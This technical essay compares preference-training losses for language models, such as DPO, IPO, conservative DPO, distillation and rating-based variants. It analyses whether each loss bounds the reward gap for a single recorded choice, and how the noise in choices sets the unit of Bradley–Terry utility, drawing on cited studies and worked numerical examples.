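The conclusion is right about the set of minima but overstates the risk in training. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%, gradient descent on separate scores leads to 12.8%, 7.7% and 79.5%. Training stops there because the policy has met its target, far from the bad minima.

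When responses share parameters, IPO can lower the preferred response's probability, but its finite target limits the drop. In the bag-of-words model of Fisch and colleagues, DPO training on "the cat sat" over "the dog sat" eventually drives the preferred sentence's probability to zero. IPO stops at its target, by which point the preferred sentence's probability has risen from 1.6% to 2.1% with β = 0.5, but fallen to 0.4% with β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the model also produces "cat cat cat" 62% of the time. The finite target therefore protects the preferred response only if β is large enough, and how large depends on how the parameters link responses.

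### Squared and logistic losses in language models

Jiang and colleagues also compared the methods on Mistral-7B, an open language model. They trained it for one pass on Anthropic's dataset, using the same learning rate and batch size for DPO and IPO. Average accuracy across 14 benchmarks was 58.3% before preference training, 62.0% after DPO and 59.1% after IPO. Much of the difference came from tests related to the training data. On one version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 39.9% to 48.8% under DPO but only to 42.2% under IPO.

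If IPO's smaller gains reflected better regularization, IPO should have preserved more of the model's other skills. Jiang and colleagues tested this by starting from two more models they had first trained on commonsense or mathematical problems.

| Benchmark | Before preference training | After DPO | After IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 84.1% | 80.1% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 64.8% | 58.9% | 58.5% |
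| MATH (competition mathematics) | 17.0% | 12.9% | 12.2% |

IPO lost less on commonsense questions and slightly more on mathematics. This is not very surprising, because a target for h within each pair doesn't directly protect answers to questions outside the preference data. The differences in mathematics are also too small to mean much without repeated runs. Jiang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which adds a penalty computed on the original fine-tuning data. They don't report β for either baseline, but if it was the same for both, IPO's target was a much smaller change from the start.

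At β = 0.1, the initial slope of the loss with respect to h is 0.05 for DPO, 1 for the published version of IPO, and 10 for IPO without the extra factor of β. With plain gradient descent, a shared learning rate would give IPO much larger early updates. An optimizer such as AdamW cancels most of this difference when every pair has the same slope.

The loss is only one of several choices that affect the outcome. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov analyse it together with the policy used to normalize the log-likelihoods and the way the responses were sampled. An informative comparison of squared and logistic losses would hold those last two choices fixed, tune β and the learning rate separately for each loss, and compare quality at the same KL divergence from the reference. Matching the divergence matters because a method that stays closer to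 the reference will look safer at any shared setting.

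## Other changes to the loss, and which of them bound the gap

IPO is one of many proposed replacements for the DPO loss, and most of the others keep the logistic function. The replacements differ in whether the loss for a pair with a single recorded choice has its minimum at a finite h. At h = 0 the slope with respect to h is usually negative, so training raises h. If the slope reaches zero at some larger h, training stops raising h there. If the slope stays negative, raising h always lowers the loss, so only the end of the training run limits the gap.

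### Conservative DPO

Label smoothing treats each recorded choice as if it had a probability ε of being wrong. Applied to DPO it gives the loss

−(1 − ε) · log σ(βh) − ε · log σ(−βh),

which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit to Mitchell (2023) under the name *conservative DPO*. Because log σ(−z) equals log σ(z) − z, this is the ordinary DPO loss plus a penalty of εβh. The slope is β(σ(βh) − (1 − ε)), which reaches zero at

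h = (1/β) · log((1 − ε)/ε).

Conservative DPO therefore bounds the gap. With ε = β = 0.1, h stops growing at 22, compared with 5 for IPO. Smoothing in effect turns each single vote into a 90% majority. Matching IPO's target would require ε = 0.38, which amounts to assuming that more than a third of the labels are wrong.

Training approaches this limit slowly. Under gradient flow with ε = β = 0.1, h covers 95% of the distance to the limit by about t = 2,600 with conservative DPO. With the plain squared IPO loss, (h − 1/(2β))², h covers 95% of the distance to its own limit by about t = 1.5. At t = 1,000, βh is 1.64 under conservative DPO and 2.18 under plain DPO, so smoothing changes little in a short run.

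Assuming that labels are noisy does not by itself give a finite limit. Chowdhury and colleagues start from the exact negative log-likelihood of a noisy label, −log(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(βh)). For one recorded choice and ε below ½, this loss keeps falling as h grows, because even if 10% of labels are wrong, this one may be right and the preference certain. They then use a standard inequality to replace the exact loss with an upper bound, the conservative DPO loss, which does have a minimum at a finite h.

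### Distillation and pessimism

Fisch and colleagues propose two other losses that pass. The first, *distillation*, trains an ordinary reward model and then fits the policy to its gaps. If the reward model puts A ahead of B by Δ, the loss for the pair is

(Δ − βh)²,

which is lowest at h = Δ/β. The recorded choice doesn't appear in this loss, so a dissenting vote has no effect unless it changes the reward model. Engineers can also add pairs that nobody has judged, since the reward model can score them. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover everything the reference policy can write, the best distilled policy is also the best policy for the original objective of reward minus KL penalty.

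Their proof assumes that the reward is finite everywhere. A reward model fitted exactly to unanimous pairs would violate this assumption, so distillation still requires early stopping or a ridge penalty when training the reward model. For a single pair and β = 0.1, the target for h is 22 if the reward model's training stops at t = 10 and 46 if it stops at t = 100.

*Pessimistic DPO* adds γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π) to the DPO loss, where γ is the weight of the penalty. This is the *forward* KL divergence, which reverses the order of the two policies in the usual KL term. The usual penalty for dropping B is finite, but the forward KL averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference policy's responses, so it becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response the reference produces.

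Fisch and colleagues find the minimum for a single pair, holding A's probability fixed and counting only the recorded responses in the penalty. The minimum is at βh = log(β/γ − 1), the same value that conservative DPO gives with ε = γ/β. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, h is again about 22.

Conservative DPO, which uses label smoothing, still allows a policy that almost always produces a third response, C, as plain DPO does. The full forward KL penalty prevents this because it grows without limit as the probabilities of A and B both approach zero.

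Fisch and colleagues also examine how pessimistic DPO and IPO treat a preference that earlier ones already imply. At β = 0.1, IPO's target gap for each recorded pair is h = 5, so if a beats b and b beats c, it puts a and c 10 apart. Adding a record that a beats c should strengthen the case for a, but it reduces the gap to 6.7 because the new record has its own target of 5. In their small bandit experiments, the same addition made no perceptible difference to pessimistic DPO. Conservative DPO has a milder form of IPO's problem. With ε = 0.1, the added record reduces βh for a and c from 4.39 to 3.27.

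### Losses that never stop pushing

Conservative DPO lowers the gap even when the labels are right. Chowdhury and colleagues object to this bias and propose a noise-corrected loss, robust DPO, whose average over random flips equals the DPO loss on clean labels:

[−(1 − ε) · log σ(βh) + ε · log σ(−βh)] / (1 − 2ε).

By the same identity as before, this equals the DPO loss minus εβh/(1 − 2ε), whereas label smoothing adds a linear penalty. For a single recorded choice, the slope is −β[σ(−βh) + ε/(1 − 2ε)], which is negative everywhere and does not approach zero, so the loss has no lower bound. With β = 1 and ε = 0.1, h reaches about 1,250 by t = 10,000 under gradient flow, while plain DPO reaches 9.2.

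Chowdhury and colleagues analyse policies in which many comparisons share a limited number of parameters, and they do not intend the loss for an isolated pair. They bound the variance of the loss by assuming that the policy's scores are bounded. When the data contain both labels, the correction works as intended. Suppose 80% of people prefer A and 10% of labels are then flipped, so that 74% of the records favour A. The corrected loss is lowest at βh = 1.39, the gap for an 80% majority. If everyone prefers A and 10% of labels are flipped, the correction also removes the effect of the flipped labels, which restores the infinite gap.

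A soft label p̂ estimates the probability that the chosen response is really better. If the loss weights the two outcomes by p̂ and 1 − p̂, it becomes conservative DPO with ε = 1 − p̂, which stops the gap at the logit of p̂. *Geometric averaging* (Furuta et al., 2024) instead compares weighted geometric means of the two responses' probabilities. This puts p̂ inside the logistic function, and the loss becomes −log σ(β(2p̂ − 1)h). Kruzhilov gives its slope as −β(2p̂ − 1) · σ(−β(2p̂ − 1)h), which is negative for every h as long as p̂ is above ½. A label of 0.8 therefore has the same effect as multiplying β by 0.6, and it doesn't stop the gap at the log-odds of 80%.

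SimPO, a popular variant with no reference policy, replaces h with m, the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token. Its loss is −log σ(βm − γ), where γ is now a target margin. The slope with respect to m is −βσ(γ − βm), which is always negative, so increasing m lowers the loss even after βm passes the target. At βm = γ, the slope is half its maximum size. A larger γ keeps the slope steep until m is larger.

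The table gives the value of βh (βm for SimPO) that minimizes each loss when a given share of the records for one pair favours A, with ε = 0.1, γ = 1 and p̂ = 0.8 for every record.

| Loss | 74% favour A | 90% favour A | A single record |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.05 | 2.20 | no finite value |
| Conservative DPO | 0.81 | 1.52 | 2.20 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 1.39 | no finite value | no lower bound |
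| Geometric soft labels | 1.74 | 3.66 | no finite value |
| SimPO | 1.71 | 3.10 | no finite value |

When some labels disagree with the majority, the gap becomes finite under most of these changes, but three of them leave it larger than DPO would. Geometric averaging is the least obvious of the three because its softer labels slow the first steps of training. However, the policy has to move further than under DPO before the gradients from the majority and dissenting records cancel.

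A loss's resistance to flipped labels is poor evidence about whether it bounds the gap. Chowdhury and colleagues report that their corrected loss withstands flipped labels better than DPO and conservative DPO on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's conversations. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and evaluated on clean ones. The paper's own method, which limits how far conflicting or extreme pairs can steer each update, did best. Performance declined more slowly with the conservative and corrected losses than with plain DPO, but still dropped noticeably at the higher rates. Both losses helped even though the conservative loss bounds the gap for a single vote and the corrected loss makes it grow faster.

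### Ratings, reward-model margins and stated strength

Several methods use information that a single vote lacks. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, assume that each pair also comes with a *rating gap* R, an estimate of how much better the chosen response is. In datasets such as UltraFeedback, the ratings come from a language model that scores each response. The paper derives three losses, which differ in whether they bound the reward gap.

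- RDPO uses −log σ(βh − (β/β₁)R), where a smaller β₁ means more trust in the ratings. The rating shifts the curve sideways but leaves the slope negative everywhere, so there is no finite minimum.
- RIPO applies the same shift to IPO's squared loss. Its minimum is at h = 1/(2β) + R/β₁, which is IPO's target plus an amount that depends on the rating.
- ML-RDPO adds (R − βh)²/(2V) to the DPO loss, where V is the assumed variance of the ratings. Its minimum is finite and satisfies βh = R + V · σ(−βh).

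ML-RDPO amounts to a ridge penalty centred on the rating gap instead of on 0. With V = 1, a rating gap of 1 gives βh = 1.23 and a rating gap of 4 gives 4.02. With V = 10, these values rise to 2.10 and 4.15, because a larger V puts less weight on the ratings and so lets the vote widen the gap more.

Under RDPO, h is roughly log(β²t)/β + R/β₁ after long training. The first term grows without limit, so the gap is still unbounded. But that term is the same for every isolated pair, so the ratings determine how much larger one pair's gap is than another's.

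In theory, ratings help because a near-certain vote gives little information about the size of a large gap. The standard guarantee for DPO allows an error that grows roughly like e^(2R_max), where R_max is the largest possible reward. Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings remove this exponential dependence for RDPO and ML-RDPO, and that moderate errors in the ratings do not eliminate the benefit. In their experiments on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, RDPO had the highest average win rate on two benchmarks and ML-RDPO the second highest, ahead of DPO, IPO, SimPO and distillation. RIPO did less well. RDPO's loss has no finite minimum, which suggests that in runs of ordinary length the extra information from ratings mattered more than a bound on the gap.

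Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, takes the strength of each preference from a reward model trained on the same comparisons, so no new judgements enter. The method multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by a weight,

σ(cΔ)/σ(Δ),

where Δ is the reward model's gap and c is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for large ones. The weight doesn't contain h, so it can't change the sign of the slope, and a single recorded choice still has no finite minimum. For positive Δ the weight lies between ½ and 2. Since the gap grows with the logarithm of training time, halving or doubling the push eventually changes βh by only about 0.69.

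If the data contain both labels in the proportions that the reward model predicts, the weights do change the optimum. For gaps below a threshold, the optimum is βh = cΔ, so the method stretches small gaps as intended. It hardly shrinks large gaps, which lie above the threshold. To keep training stable, Rho leaves strongly contradicted records at full weight, so the formula lowers βh by at most log 2. With Δ = 5 and c = 0.2, the optimum is 4.69, whereas scaling by c would give 1. On summaries of Reddit posts, Rho reports a net win-rate advantage of about 5% over the strongest baseline at standard sampling temperatures. According to an ablation, most of the improvement comes from stretching small gaps.

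Annotators can also state how strong their preference is. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, turn these strength labels into margins M and divide by a scale q that a small network predicts for each prompt. The main version of the loss is

−log σ((βh − M)/q).

This loss has a negative slope at every h, so stated strength moves the point where the push weakens, as SimPO's margin does, but the gap keeps growing. A larger scale q weakens the early updates but leads to a larger gap after long training, when βh is roughly M + q · log(β²t/q²). With M = 0 and β²t = 1,000, βh is about 4.1 for a prompt with q = ½ and about 11 for one with q = 2.

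To estimate q, Khorasani and colleagues train five auxiliary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and compare their gaps on the remaining prompts with the stated strengths. They keep q between ½ and 2 and fix its geometric mean at 1. They also prove when known margins could determine a prompt's scale, given the values inside the logistic function. This requires that the margins cannot all be written as differences between numbers assigned to the responses. If a beats b with margin 1, b beats c with margin 1 and a beats c with margin 2, assigning 2, 1 and 0 to a, b and c reproduces all three margins, so the scale is undetermined. If the last margin is 3 instead, no such numbers exist, and the scale is determined. Most prompts in their data have only one pair, which is never enough to meet the condition. The network therefore relies on similarities between prompts, and Khorasani and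 colleagues do not claim that its scale equals the annotators' true noise.

Their best version also divides log-probabilities by response length. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained this way won 68.0% of comparisons with DPO on 400 prompts and 65.3% on 800, as scored by a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval its length-controlled win rate was 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. Three things changed at once, so these figures don't isolate the effect of stated strength.

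### A unique estimate

*Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (ICML 2025) addresses a different weakness. The DPO loss can have more than one minimizer, but only one has implicit rewards that increase linearly with the true reward. The proposed energy-based model always has a unique maximum-likelihood estimate, which has this linear relationship. Its practical loss accepts pairs or larger sets of responses, and the paper reports better results than DPO on open benchmarks.

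Uniqueness and a bounded gap are separate properties. IPO bounds h for a recorded pair but allows many policies when a third response is missing from the data. A proof that an estimate is unique doesn't determine how large a gap a single vote should produce. The energy-based model therefore mainly addresses the problem of probability drifting to responses that nobody compared.

### Summaries with a length bias

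Fisch and colleagues tested several of these losses on data with a deliberate length bias. They trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries and relabelled every pair with it, so that this *oracle* defined true quality. The longer summary, meaning one with at least 10% more tokens, was preferred in 61% of the relabelled pairs. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the share of pairs where the longer summary was preferred ranged from 20% to 80%, in steps of 10 percentage points.

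They trained DPO, IPO, pessimistic DPO and three kinds of distillation on each set. The simplest kind of distillation used one reward model trained on the same biased pairs, and the second added the forward KL penalty. The third used an ensemble of five reward models, trained on subsets in which the longer summary was preferred in 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of pairs. With the ensemble, the policy only has to match whichever reward model fits it best on the current batch, while the penalty keeps the policy near the reference.

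Every policy started from a copy of PaLM-2-XS, a small Google model, that had been fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Training lasted 10,000 steps, with 16 examples per step. Fisch and colleagues used a validation set to choose β from seven values between 0.01 and 100, and they tuned IPO's coefficient over a similar range. They measured each method's *advantage*, which is the average oracle reward of its summaries minus the starting policy's average of about −1.

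| Share of pairs in which the longer summary was preferred | Largest advantage | Comparison with DPO and IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | generally the ensemble | all three distilled methods significantly better (p < 0.01) |
| Above 60% | distillation from one reward model | significantly better than both (p < 0.01) |

Training produced sizable advantages at every level of bias. Low shares were harder because the oracle tends to favour longer summaries. Pessimistic DPO did no better than the distilled methods. Since both IPO and pessimistic DPO have finite minima, a bound on the gap can't by itself explain why distillation did better. A more likely reason is that distillation gives different pairs different targets.

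The ensemble also benefited from its designers' knowledge of the bias. When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy mostly matched the reward models trained on subsets that favoured long ones. Fisch and colleagues had built those subsets around length, the same feature they had biased. Someone who didn't know which feature was misleading would not have known to build the subsets this way.

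Without a planted bias, the differences between methods were small. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with a Gemini model as judge, the ensemble beat the starting policy in 65.8% of comparisons, single distillation in 65.6% and DPO in 64.2%. In direct comparisons, the ensemble won 49.7% against DPO and lost 46.9%, while single distillation and DPO each won 48.2% against the other.

### Where the finite values come from

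For the losses that pass the test, the minimum for one recorded choice depends on the following quantities.

| Loss | βh at the minimum | What sets βh |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | ½ | the form of the loss |
| Conservative DPO | log((1 − ε)/ε) | the assumed error rate ε |
| Pessimistic DPO (single-pair approximation) | log(β/γ − 1) | β and the penalty weight γ |
| Distillation | Δ | a reward model |
| RIPO | ½ + (β/β₁)R | ratings, β and the trust placed in them |
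| ML-RDPO | slightly above R if V is small | ratings and their assumed variance V |

For IPO, conservative DPO and distillation, h is inversely proportional to β, so halving β doubles h. For pessimistic DPO with γ = 0.01, however, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises h only from 22 to 28, and at β = 0.02 the penalty cancels the vote and h stays at 0.

The first three losses give the same gap to a pair where one response has a typo and a pair where one response recommends a lethal dose instead of a safe one, if each pair has a single vote for the better response. The other three can give the pairs different gaps, but only if the ratings or the reward model already distinguish them. A reward model trained only on choices may not, since its gaps reflect how consistently people chose and how long it trained. Ratings can record that a lethal dose is far worse than a typo, but someone still has to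 decide how many units of reward one rating point should equal.

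## Choice noise as the unit of fitted utility

The unit of a Bradley–Terry reward is the amount of noise in the judges' choices. Suppose a judge values A over B by an amount V, measured in dollars for concreteness. When the judge chooses, a random error of typical size s shifts this difference, and the judge picks A if the result is above zero. If the error follows a logistic distribution, then

P(A chosen over B) = σ(V/s).

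This is the Bradley–Terry formula with Δ = V/s. Doubling both V and s changes none of the probabilities, so even unlimited choice data can determine only their ratio. The usual formula sets s = 1. A reward gap of 3 therefore means the difference in value is three times the noise scale, but the size of both remains unknown.

This problem is familiar in discrete choice, a branch of economics that infers preferences from decisions such as how to travel to work. *The BCHOICE Procedure*, SAS's manual for a program that fits such models, lists shifts in location and scale as two important identification issues and refers readers to Train's 2009 textbook. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* writes the model with a parameter μ, which corresponds to 1/s. Only the products of μ and the utility coefficients can be estimated, so analysts commonly set μ to 1. Bierlaire warns that μ still exists,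 which matters when someone applies the model in a specific context. DPO has the same ambiguity because its β is the KL weight divided by the noise scale, and Kruzhilov notes that the loss can't separate the two.

The convention would be harmless if every pair and every judge had the same noise scale. All gaps would then be proportional to differences in value, just as lengths in feet are proportional to lengths in metres. When the noise scale varies, the same difference in value can produce different gaps.

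| | Value of A over B (V) | Noise scale (s) | Reward gap (V/s) | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful judge, small stakes | $0.10 | $0.01 | 10 | 99.995% |
| Uncertain judge, large stakes | $5 | $5 | 1 | 73% |

The uncertain judge cares fifty times as much about getting A but contributes a tenth as much reward. If the careful judge becomes even more consistent, so that s falls to a tenth of a cent, the gap rises to 100. As s approaches 0, the gap grows without limit, although A is still worth only ten cents more than B. If A and B were worth the same, the gap would be 0 however small the noise. An infinite gap from vanishing noise therefore shows that V is positive, but not how large it is.

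### Noise within a judge and disagreement between judges

*Static Discrete Choice Models*, a chapter of econometrics notes, defines the random part of a choice as the part of utility that the person choosing can observe but the analyst can't, so it need not be a mistake. In preference data, this randomness may come from one judge answering differently on different days, or from different judges wanting different things.

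Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the Bradley–Terry model from disagreement between annotators alone. They assume that each response has one true utility, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to it and always picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution across annotators, the share who pick A is σ(Δ). Because no annotator is unsure, the noise scale measures how much annotators differ from one another. They add that the same formula follows if the scores are fixed and the comparison itself is random.

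Pooled votes can't show whether individual judges waver or whether they disagree with each other. If 80% of recorded choices favour A, every judge might pick A 80% of the time, or 80% of the judges might always pick A and the rest always pick B. The pooled gap is 1.39 in both cases. Asking each judge twice would distinguish the cases, because wavering judges would contradict themselves 32% of the time and judges with fixed answers never would. Fitting each judge separately would also distinguish them, giving every wavering judge a gap of 1.39 and every judge with a fixed answer an infinite gap, in favour of A for some and B for others.

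When the noise comes from disagreement between people, the fitted gap depends on how evenly they split, not on how much they care. If a hundred people would each pay ten cents to get A instead of B, and all of them choose A, the fitted gap is infinite. If sixty people would each pay $1,000 for A and forty would each pay $1,000 for B, the gap is log(60/40), or about 0.41, and it would be the same if each of them would pay only one cent.

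The fitted gap can even have the opposite sign from the average difference in value. If the sixty who prefer A would each pay one cent to get it and the forty who prefer B would each pay $1,000, the gap is 0.41 in favour of A, although the average person values B about $400 more. The logistic assumption rules this case out, because a symmetric distribution has the same mean and median. But we can't tell from the votes alone whether the assumption holds.

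Noise scales seem to differ between groups. In a travel-choice model published by EPFL (2018), the estimated scale for one group of travellers is 4.18, with a standard error of about 0.3. A difference in cost and time that would lead 60% of the other travellers to prefer one option would lead 84% of this group to prefer it. Such an estimate assumes that both groups value time and money alike, because otherwise the more consistent group might simply care more about them.

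### Spelling errors and dangerous medical advice

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two improvements that people would choose almost every time. One removes an obvious spelling error from a response. The other replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate information. The Bradley–Terry model assigns both improvements the same importance because people choose them equally often, although the medical correction matters far more.

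They also prove that no algorithm that learns only from such choices can always find the best model. The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, each better on one. One developer cares more about the first prompt and another cares more about the second, but they agree on which response to each prompt is better. Their choices therefore produce identical datasets, so any algorithm must recommend the same model to both, which is the wrong model for one of them.

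This proof covers deterministic preferences, since the developers' answers contain no noise. It doesn't rule out learning preference strength from how often people's choices vary, which would work if the noise scale were the same for both prompts and there were enough repeated votes to measure the frequencies. Whitfill and Slocum reply that choice frequencies can misrepresent importance, as in the spelling example, and that real datasets usually have only one comparison per pair.

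Utility can also be measured in money. Bierlaire (2025), in *Moneymetric and heteroscedastic specification*, points out that analysts can fix the cost coefficient at −1 instead of fixing the noise scale. Utilities are then in units of currency, and analysts must estimate the noise scale s from the data, which requires choices between options with different prices. If A costs c dollars more than B, the probability of choosing A becomes σ((V − c)/s).

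| Extra price of A | Careful judge (V = $0.10, s = $0.01) | Uncertain judge (V = $5, s = $5) |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 99.995% choose A | 73% |
| $0.10 | 50% | 73% |
| $0.12 | 12% | 73% |
| $5 | 0% | 50% |
| $10 | 0% | 27% |

The price of A at which the judge is equally likely to choose either response gives V, and how sharply the choice probabilities change around that price gives s. A preference that looks unanimous when both responses are free has a finite strength, which can be measured once A costs enough that the judge sometimes chooses the other response.

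Whitfill and Slocum used a simpler method. They asked five labelers how much they would pay for the better response in more than 25,000 pairs from Anthropic's conversations and Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare language models. The payments were hypothetical. The labelers reported that stating an amount added roughly 6–10% to the time per pair. To make the labelers' answers comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation.

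They then trained one policy with DPO on the choices alone and another with a squared loss that fits implicit reward gaps to the stated amounts. On held-out pairs, the second policy's gaps had a 55.92% lower mean squared error relative to the stated amounts. They conclude that the amounts contain information about preference strength that the Bradley–Terry fit does not capture.

This comparison favours the second policy, because its training minimized the same kind of error in the same units. If DPO's gaps were twice the stated amounts, they would capture relative strength perfectly, but their squared error would be as large as if the model had predicted zero for every pair. Unless the DPO gaps are first rescaled to best fit the amounts, the 55.92% reflects the difference in units as well as any difference in how well the gaps capture relative strength. The correlation between gaps and amounts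 would be a better test because it doesn't depend on the units.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the Bradley–Terry model implies a logistic distribution of stated amounts, whereas the actual distribution has a sharper peak and thinner tails. But the model assumes logistic noise only for a given pair. The distribution over thousands of pairs also depends on how much their true differences vary, so its shape is weak evidence against logistic noise.

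Another of their experiments tests whether preference strengths help in choosing between whole models. Labelers judged responses to three prompts, giving both a choice and an amount for each. They then said which of two models they preferred overall, when the models differed only on those prompts. Fitting the amounts put more weight on a model the labeler liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the rates were 91.7% for fitting the amounts and 33.3% for DPO. If each model gives one fixed response per prompt, DPO favors the model that wins more of the three prompts. Counting wins was therefore usually good enough, but it did badly when one important prompt outweighed the other two.

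The benefits were less clear in full training runs on the collected data. On held-out prompts, training on amounts produced the preferred response 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for DPO. Weighting prompts by the stated amounts widened the difference to 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on pairs that differed mainly in style, with 66.7% compared with 55.6%. Training on amounts seems to have shifted effort from style towards larger improvements, as intended. Both policies lost nearly every comparison on Arena-Hard, a test against a GPT-4 model, with win rates of 5.9% and 3.8%.

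The effect was larger in a simulation by Whitfill and Slocum, who used an existing reward model as the ground truth and labelled each pair with either its reward difference or only the sign of that difference. The policy trained on differences gained 50% more reward than the DPO policy trained on signs. The sign-only labels had no noise, so repeating them would not have revealed preference strengths. However, the same reward model also scored the results, and real annotators can't report strengths that accurately.

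### How much depends on the shape of the noise

Logistic noise has no maximum size, so however much better A is, the model leaves some chance that an error will make the judge pick B. A larger V therefore always fits a unanimous record better, which is why the gap diverges. The same happens with normal noise, which leads to the Thurstone model that Sun and colleagues also discuss.

Bounded noise gives a different result. Suppose the error in the difference is equally likely to take any value between −a and a. Then

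P(A chosen over B) = (V + a)/(2a) for V between −a and a,

and the probability is exactly 1 once V reaches a. If A wins 9 comparisons out of 10, the best estimate of V is 0.8a, and if A wins 99 out of 100, it is 0.98a. If A wins every time, all values of V from a upwards fit equally well. Unanimity then shows only that V is at least a. The same is true if each response has its own independent, uniformly distributed error, though the values below a change.

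The assumed shape of the noise distribution also affects large finite gaps. The table expresses V as a multiple of the difference that would make people choose A 75% of the time, which makes the distributions comparable.

| Share choosing A | Logistic noise | Normal noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 4.2 | 3.4 | 1.96 |
| 99.99% | 8.4 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
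| 100% | no finite value | no finite value | at least 2 |

The logistic and normal columns are close up to 90%, the range where most disagreement occurs, and diverge above it. A preference of 99.99% is more than eight times as strong as one of 75% under logistic noise, but only twice as strong under uniform noise.

Chains of comparisons can help test the shape of the noise distribution. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A should beat C 90% of the time under logistic noise, 91% under normal noise and 100% under uniform noise. A few dozen comparisons of A with C would probably rule out uniform noise. Distinguishing logistic from normal noise would take thousands.

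Unanimous votes for A cannot set an upper limit on V under any noise distribution, because making A better never makes people less likely to choose it. They do set a lower limit under all three distributions. If V were below about 0.96 times the 75% difference, ten votes out of ten would occur less than 5% of the time under each of them. With a thousand unanimous votes, the corresponding limits are 5.3 times the 75% difference for logistic noise, 4.1 for normal noise and 2.0 for uniform noise, so without knowing which distribution is correct, we can conclude only that V is at least about twice the 75% difference.

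All these limits are in units of noise, so the same limit can correspond to very different amounts of value. The 75% difference might be worth a fraction of a cent for a typo that judges spot easily, and a great deal for two treatment plans that are hard to compare. Ten unanimous votes put both pairs above the same limit.

### When larger gaps do reflect stronger preferences

People tend to make fewer errors when the difference between two options is larger. Sun and colleagues assume this in their theory, citing psychological research, and the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of their assumption. So among similar pairs judged by similar people, a higher choice frequency is reasonable evidence of a stronger preference. If judges pick the accurate translation over a slightly wrong one 70% of the time and over a badly wrong one 95% of the time, the higher percentage probably reflects the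 worse error.

But the effects of judges and responses are hard to separate. Sun and colleagues calculate what share of labels would be correct if response utilities were normally distributed with standard deviation σₓ and the annotators' ability were b, the inverse of the noise scale. The share depends only on the product bσₓ. When b²σₓ² is 1, about 67% of labels are correct, and when it is 10, about 84% are. Careful judges comparing similar responses can therefore be as accurate as careless judges comparing very different ones.

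*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) argues that standard RLHF can learn the strength of a preference only through how the reward model generalizes between comparisons. It looks for additional evidence of strength in signals such as response time, since people often choose faster when their preference is stronger. But some annotators are faster than others, and some tasks take longer to read, so the method compares response times only within groups, such as the answers of a single annotator, and uses only the order of the times.

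Within each group, the method ranks comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to put its reward gaps in the same order. In simulations where the true utilities were known, it matched a Bradley–Terry model trained on all the data while using 61–83% of it. Shuffling the response times removed this advantage, so it came from the information in the times.

This ordering doesn't bound the gaps. For a single ranking, multiplying all the gaps by a number greater than one keeps the order and makes the observed ranking more probable, so the likelihood again has no maximum at finite gaps. With one comparison per group, the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss. Response times can also mislead in the spelling example, because an obvious typo takes only a moment to spot, so a quick answer may indicate an easy decision instead of an important one.

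A different defence is that rewards need only rank responses correctly. Sun and colleagues show that any transformation that preserves the order of the rewards is good enough for some uses. For example, if a system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, it makes no difference whether that response is ahead by 1 or by 100, so even an infinite gap is harmless as long as the rewards are in the right order.

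When outcomes are uncertain, choosing the best action requires knowing the size of the reward gaps as well as the ranking. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action that is always mediocre and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. Suppose the mediocre outcome has a reward of 1, the good one has 2 and the risky action succeeds 90% of the time. If the catastrophe has a reward of 0, the risky action averages 1.8 and is the better choice. If the catastrophe has a reward of −20, the average is −0.2 and the safe action is better, even though the three outcomes are ranked the same way. The size of the gaps also determines how far KL-penalized training moves the policy.

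Rewards can also be used only to predict choices, as in a leaderboard of language models. Sun and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena compared 130 models in more than 1.7 million matches. People who consult the leaderboard want to know how often one model would beat another, so the noise is part of what they want to predict. If one model would always beat another, no finite reward gap is large enough to predict that result exactly.

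Disagreement about related pairs can help calibrate a gap. Suppose 60% of judges prefer a correct dose to one that is 5% too high, and 69% prefer it to one that is 10% too high. The gaps are 0.41 and 0.80, which suggests about 0.08 per percentage point of overdose. A dose 100% too high would then have a finite gap of about 8, even if no judge chose it. But the unit still depends on how easily judges notice small dosing errors. If typos are easier to notice, one typo may get as large a gap as a large overdose.

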